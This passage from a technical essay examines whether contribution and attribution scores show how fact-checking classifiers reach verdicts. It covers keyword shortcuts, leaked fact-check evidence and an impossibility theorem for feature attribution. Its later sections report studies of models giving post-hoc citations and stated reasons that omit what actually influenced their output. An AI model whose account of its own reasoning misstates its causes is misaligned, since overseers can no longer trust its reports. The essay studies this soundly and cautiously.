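When the claim gives the correct date, the passage contributes +0.40 to the correct label in the classifier that compares the claim with the passage, and −0.40 in the one that looks for the word "hoax". The contribution score therefore distinguishes the two classifiers, but only on an input designed to separate them.

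Defenders can fairly count this as a success for their approach, since the remedy was another counterfactual. But a developer would have to suspect such a shortcut before writing the test, and each test rules out only some alternatives. A classifier that checks whether "hoax" appears in the same sentence as the claim's date would pass the test with the 1934 claim and fail only when the developer removed the sentence containing "hoax".

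### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which reflect how the model reached its output, from merely plausible ones. "The passage gives a different date from the claim" is a plausible explanation of both classifiers' verdicts on the 1931 claim, but it is faithful only for the classifier that compares the passage with the claim. People rating the explanation would see the same claim, passage and verdict in both cases, so their ratings couldn't show which classifier it described correctly.

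The score of 0.40 is accurate for both classifiers, but it does not show that either one understood the passage.

Abbas and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation requires both support and causal influence, but it can still miss this mistake. The classifier that looks for "hoax" meets both conditions on the 1931 claim, because the passage refutes the claim and changed the output. Its citation correctly identifies the source of the verdict without accurately showing how the classifier reached it.

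### Fact-checkers that did not need the claim

Real classifiers have come close to this invented one. In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021) trained separate classifiers on political claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes, on evidence for those claims, and on both. The evidence for each claim was up to ten snippets that Google returned for it, excluding results from the site that had published the fact-check. The table shows macro-F1, which is low throughout partly because the datasets have five or six labels.

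| Input | Snopes, random forest | Snopes, BERT | PolitiFact, random forest | PolitiFact, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.231 | 0.312 | 0.255 | 0.282 |
| Evidence only | 0.280 | 0.321 | 0.299 | 0.359 |
| Both | 0.271 | 0.313 | 0.304 | 0.292 |

Adding the claim to the evidence made little difference in most cases, but BERT did considerably worse on PolitiFact. Hansen and colleagues point out that a search might return the same evidence for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat". A classifier that reads only the evidence then can't label both correctly.

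They also removed the snippets one at a time. The random forest given both the claim and the evidence quickly got worse, so the evidence contributed a lot to its performance, yet the model did about as well without the claim. This is the clearest sign in the study that a large knowledge contribution can come from a shortcut. The BERT model given both inputs barely changed, so its contribution scores would probably have been small.

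Hansen and colleagues conclude that models given both the claim and the evidence aren't learning to reason, which goes further than their results. Training a classifier on evidence alone shows that the evidence contains a usable signal, but not that a classifier given both inputs relies on it. The snippets may also restate the claim, because the search engine chose them to match it, in which case a classifier could reason soundly from a snippet alone.

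Later work repeated the result and found a likely cause. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) examined 16,244 false or misleading claims from MultiFC, the source of Hansen and colleagues' data. For 69.7% of the claims, automatic rules found at least one snippet that came from a fact-checking article or discussed whether the claim was true. One such snippet, about a woman supposedly found on a desert island through Google Earth, included "The story is a hoax". The researchers checked 230 of the flagged snippets by hand and confirmed 83.9%.

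On PolitiFact, a BERT classifier labelled 51.3% of claims correctly from the snippets alone and 51.9% when it also had the claim. With snippets alone, it was right on 59.2% of claims with leaked evidence and 23.0% of the rest, so it probably got much of its accuracy from verdicts that fact-checkers had already published.

Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022), in another paper called *Automatic Fake News Detection*, suspected that classifiers were relying on style and emotion, so they removed everything except nouns, verbs and adjectives from the text. After this filtering, adding the claim to the evidence raised macro-F1 on Snopes by 0.046, whereas adding it to the unfiltered evidence had lowered the score by 0.003. On PolitiFact, adding the claim didn't help after any of the changes they tried. They take the Snopes result as support for their suspicion. But the evidence-only classifier scored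 0.294 on Snopes after the filtering and 0.298 before it, so it had hardly depended on the removed words. The filter would also keep words such as "hoax" and "false", since they are a noun and an adjective.

A similar shortcut exists for images. In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to judge whether a news photograph belonged with its caption, using only six similarity scores computed from the photograph, caption and retrieved evidence. It reached 90.0% accuracy on a standard dataset, compared with 90.3% for the best earlier system in their comparison. With only the similarity between photograph and caption, it reached 80.7%, so the retrieved evidence added about nine points even though the network checked no facts. The method works because a search for a genuine pair often returns the same photograph or caption. It did worse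 when someone had altered a name, date or place in the caption.

Newer benchmarks that try to exclude fact-checking articles can still leak information. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, separated evidence published before a claim from evidence published later. On AVeriTeC, allowing later evidence raised a language model's accuracy from 78.2% to 84.4%. They attribute about half of this gain to hindsight. The rest reflects how little evidence remained after filtering, since many web pages had no reliable publication date. They found almost no gain on QuanTemp++, a dataset where little of the evidence was published after the claims. Leaked evidence would get a high contribution score on the benchmark, but it wouldn't be available to anyone checking a new claim.

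The opposite shortcut, relying on cues in the claim, can make knowledge look unimportant. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa did better with claims alone than with claims and accompanying text on both MultiFC and LIAR-PLUS, a set of political claims. On LIAR-PLUS, its accuracy was 28.7% with claims alone and 20.5% with both. A low contribution score there might reflect the model's use of these cues rather than a lack of useful evidence.

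Developers may need several methods to find shortcuts. Augenstein describes a comparison between methods that identify influential training examples and methods that identify influential neurons. The two kinds of method identified different knowledge behind the same prediction. Combining them was better than using either alone at finding cases where a model had overfitted to particular word patterns.

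### A theorem about what scores can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. It concerns attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is a general form of the efficiency property of Shapley values: the scores $\Phi_j$ for the features of an input $x$ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

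$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)].$$

A method is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

The theorem also requires three conditions:

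- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value. The researchers say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few possible values.
- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The model comes from a class flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition, but a class containing only linear models doesn't.

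A user sees the scores and has to decide which of two behaviours the model shows near the input, such as whether its output rises or falls as the feature increases. Specificity is the probability of correctly recognising one behaviour, and sensitivity the probability of correctly recognising the other, each in the worst case over all models that behave that way. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

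Someone who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would reach a total of exactly 1.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the only feature is the opening year in the passage, which ranges from 1930 to 1939, and the baseline is the classifier's average output over all ten years. The claim gives 1931 and the passage gives 1934. A sensible classifier assigns "refuted" a probability of 0.20 if the passage gives 1931 and 0.80 for any other year. A faulty classifier assigns 0.20 if the passage gives 1935 and 0.80 for any other year. Both output 0.80 for 1934 and average 0.74 over the ten years, so any complete method gives the year a score of 0.06 in both cases. Yet changing 1934 to 1935 has no effect on the sensible classifier and reverses the faulty one's verdict.

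The theorem concerns the worst case, and ordinary training may rarely produce such pairs of models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tried to predict from the scores whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. None of the datasets involved text or retrieval, so the results don't show how often these methods fail for fact-checkers.

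Shapley values for retrieved passages usually treat each passage as either present or absent. The theorem does not cover inputs with only two possible values, but a similar problem remains. The duplicate passage A and passage D, which works only together with E, have equal Shapley values, although deleting A has a very different effect from deleting D.

With/without differences and leave-one-out scores avoid the problem because they measure only the effect of removing the passage. The researcher has run the classifier without it and doesn't have to infer the result. The problem returns when someone uses these scores to predict how the classifier would respond to a different passage. In the example with ten years, the difference between 0.80 and the output with no passage wouldn't show what happens at 1935 either.

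Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on enough relevant inputs to answer it. This can take a lot of computation. In one example with ten features, they estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to have more than a 90% chance of detecting that a model is sensitive to small changes. For the bridge passage, a developer could run the model on all ten years.

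*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Duplicate passages create this kind of difficulty. If one classifier relies on passage A and an equally accurate one relies on its duplicate, passage B, a ranking that puts A first for both is wrong about the second classifier.

### Citations and stated reasons

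Many fact-checkers also explain their own decisions, either by citing a passage or by writing out their reasons. Both kinds of explanation may come after the decision they appear to justify. Abbas and colleagues use the term "post-rationalisation" for choosing a citation to fit an existing answer. They take the term from a 2025 study by Wallat and others, which measured the tendency in one large commercial model. They also describe a 2026 study by van Dort and Heuss, in which a model with 8 billion parameters used simple heuristics to choose citations, in parallel with the process that produced the answer.

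In an experiment with edited passages, when one of the four larger models took a claim from the passages, its citation pointed to a passage containing the stated value in 86% to 99.5% of cases. But these models attached citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the passages, so the presence of a citation didn't show whether the claim came from the passages.

Deng and colleagues tested verifiers that return a label and cite sentences to justify it. They deleted the cited sentences, ran the verifier again, and repeated this for four rounds. A verifier that depends on its evidence should switch to "not enough information". In one example, Llama 3 8B labelled the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London as supported. When the researchers removed the sentence it had cited, it kept the label and cited another sentence that didn't justify it.

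The table shows results for three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER. The last two columns give the share of the original accuracy that remained after the researchers removed the cited sentences.

| Version | Original accuracy | Left after one round | Left after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Fine-tuning that includes missing evidence | 95.7% | 1% | Almost 0% |

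Deng and colleagues attribute the persisting verdicts to memory, but there are other possible reasons. The remaining sentences may still have supported some claims, and a claim's wording can reveal its label. The researchers also excluded claims labelled "not enough information", so ordinary fine-tuning never taught the model to give that answer.

The third version comes close to a perfect score, but the test doesn't show how it uses its evidence. It learned to return the original label when the key sentences were present and to abstain when they were missing. A model could do this by checking whether a relevant sentence is present and then taking the label from memory. It would abstain when the evidence was removed, as the test requires, without ever comparing the evidence with the claim. Reversing a fact in the sentence would expose this.

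Written reasons need a similar check, because a model can leave out something that influenced it. Abbas and colleagues cite 2023 evidence from Turpin and others that models rationalise after the fact. One test is to add a hint to the classifier's prompt, such as a note that a well-known website rated the claim false, and ask for reasons before the label. If the hint changes labels more often than repeating the request does, but the model cites only the dates in the passages, its stated reasoning omits a measured cause. The model may also mention the hint but give the same label without it.

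The edited passages in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues resemble misleading hints. Qwen2.5 14B gave the false value but mentioned the conflict in 140 cases, about a quarter of its results. The 7-billion-parameter version did so once, although it usually followed the edited passages even on facts it could produce unaided. Its answers usually cited the passages that had changed them but almost never mentioned the conflict. This isn't strong evidence of concealment, because the prompts asked for cited answers, not an account of the model's reasoning.

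Written reasons can also conflict with the label, as they did in the Labor Day example. A contribution score would measure the effect of the passages on the label, but it couldn't show whether the written reasoning affected the label too.

### Which claims a score can support

The table applies these distinctions to the verdict on the original bridge claim.

| Statement | Is a contribution score enough? | What else it requires |
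|---|---|---|
| The passages raised the probability of "refuted" by 0.50 compared with an empty evidence field | Yes | Nothing |
| The label would have been "supported" with an empty field | Yes, if it includes the starting probability | Nothing |
| The content of the passages mattered, not just their presence | No | A run with unrelated text |
| The classifier responds to the date in the passages | No | Runs with edited dates, including one that still contradicts the claim |
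| The classifier takes the claim into account | No | The same passages with the opposite claim |
| The classifier compares the two dates to reach its label | No | Changes to the model's internal values |
| The bridge did not open in 1931 | No | Reliable evidence about the bridge |

More runs can strengthen the evidence that the classifier compares dates by ruling out simpler explanations, such as a reaction to the word "hoax". But scores based on outputs can't establish this, however many inputs a developer tries, because a program that looked up every answer in a huge table could match the classifier on all of them without comparing any dates.
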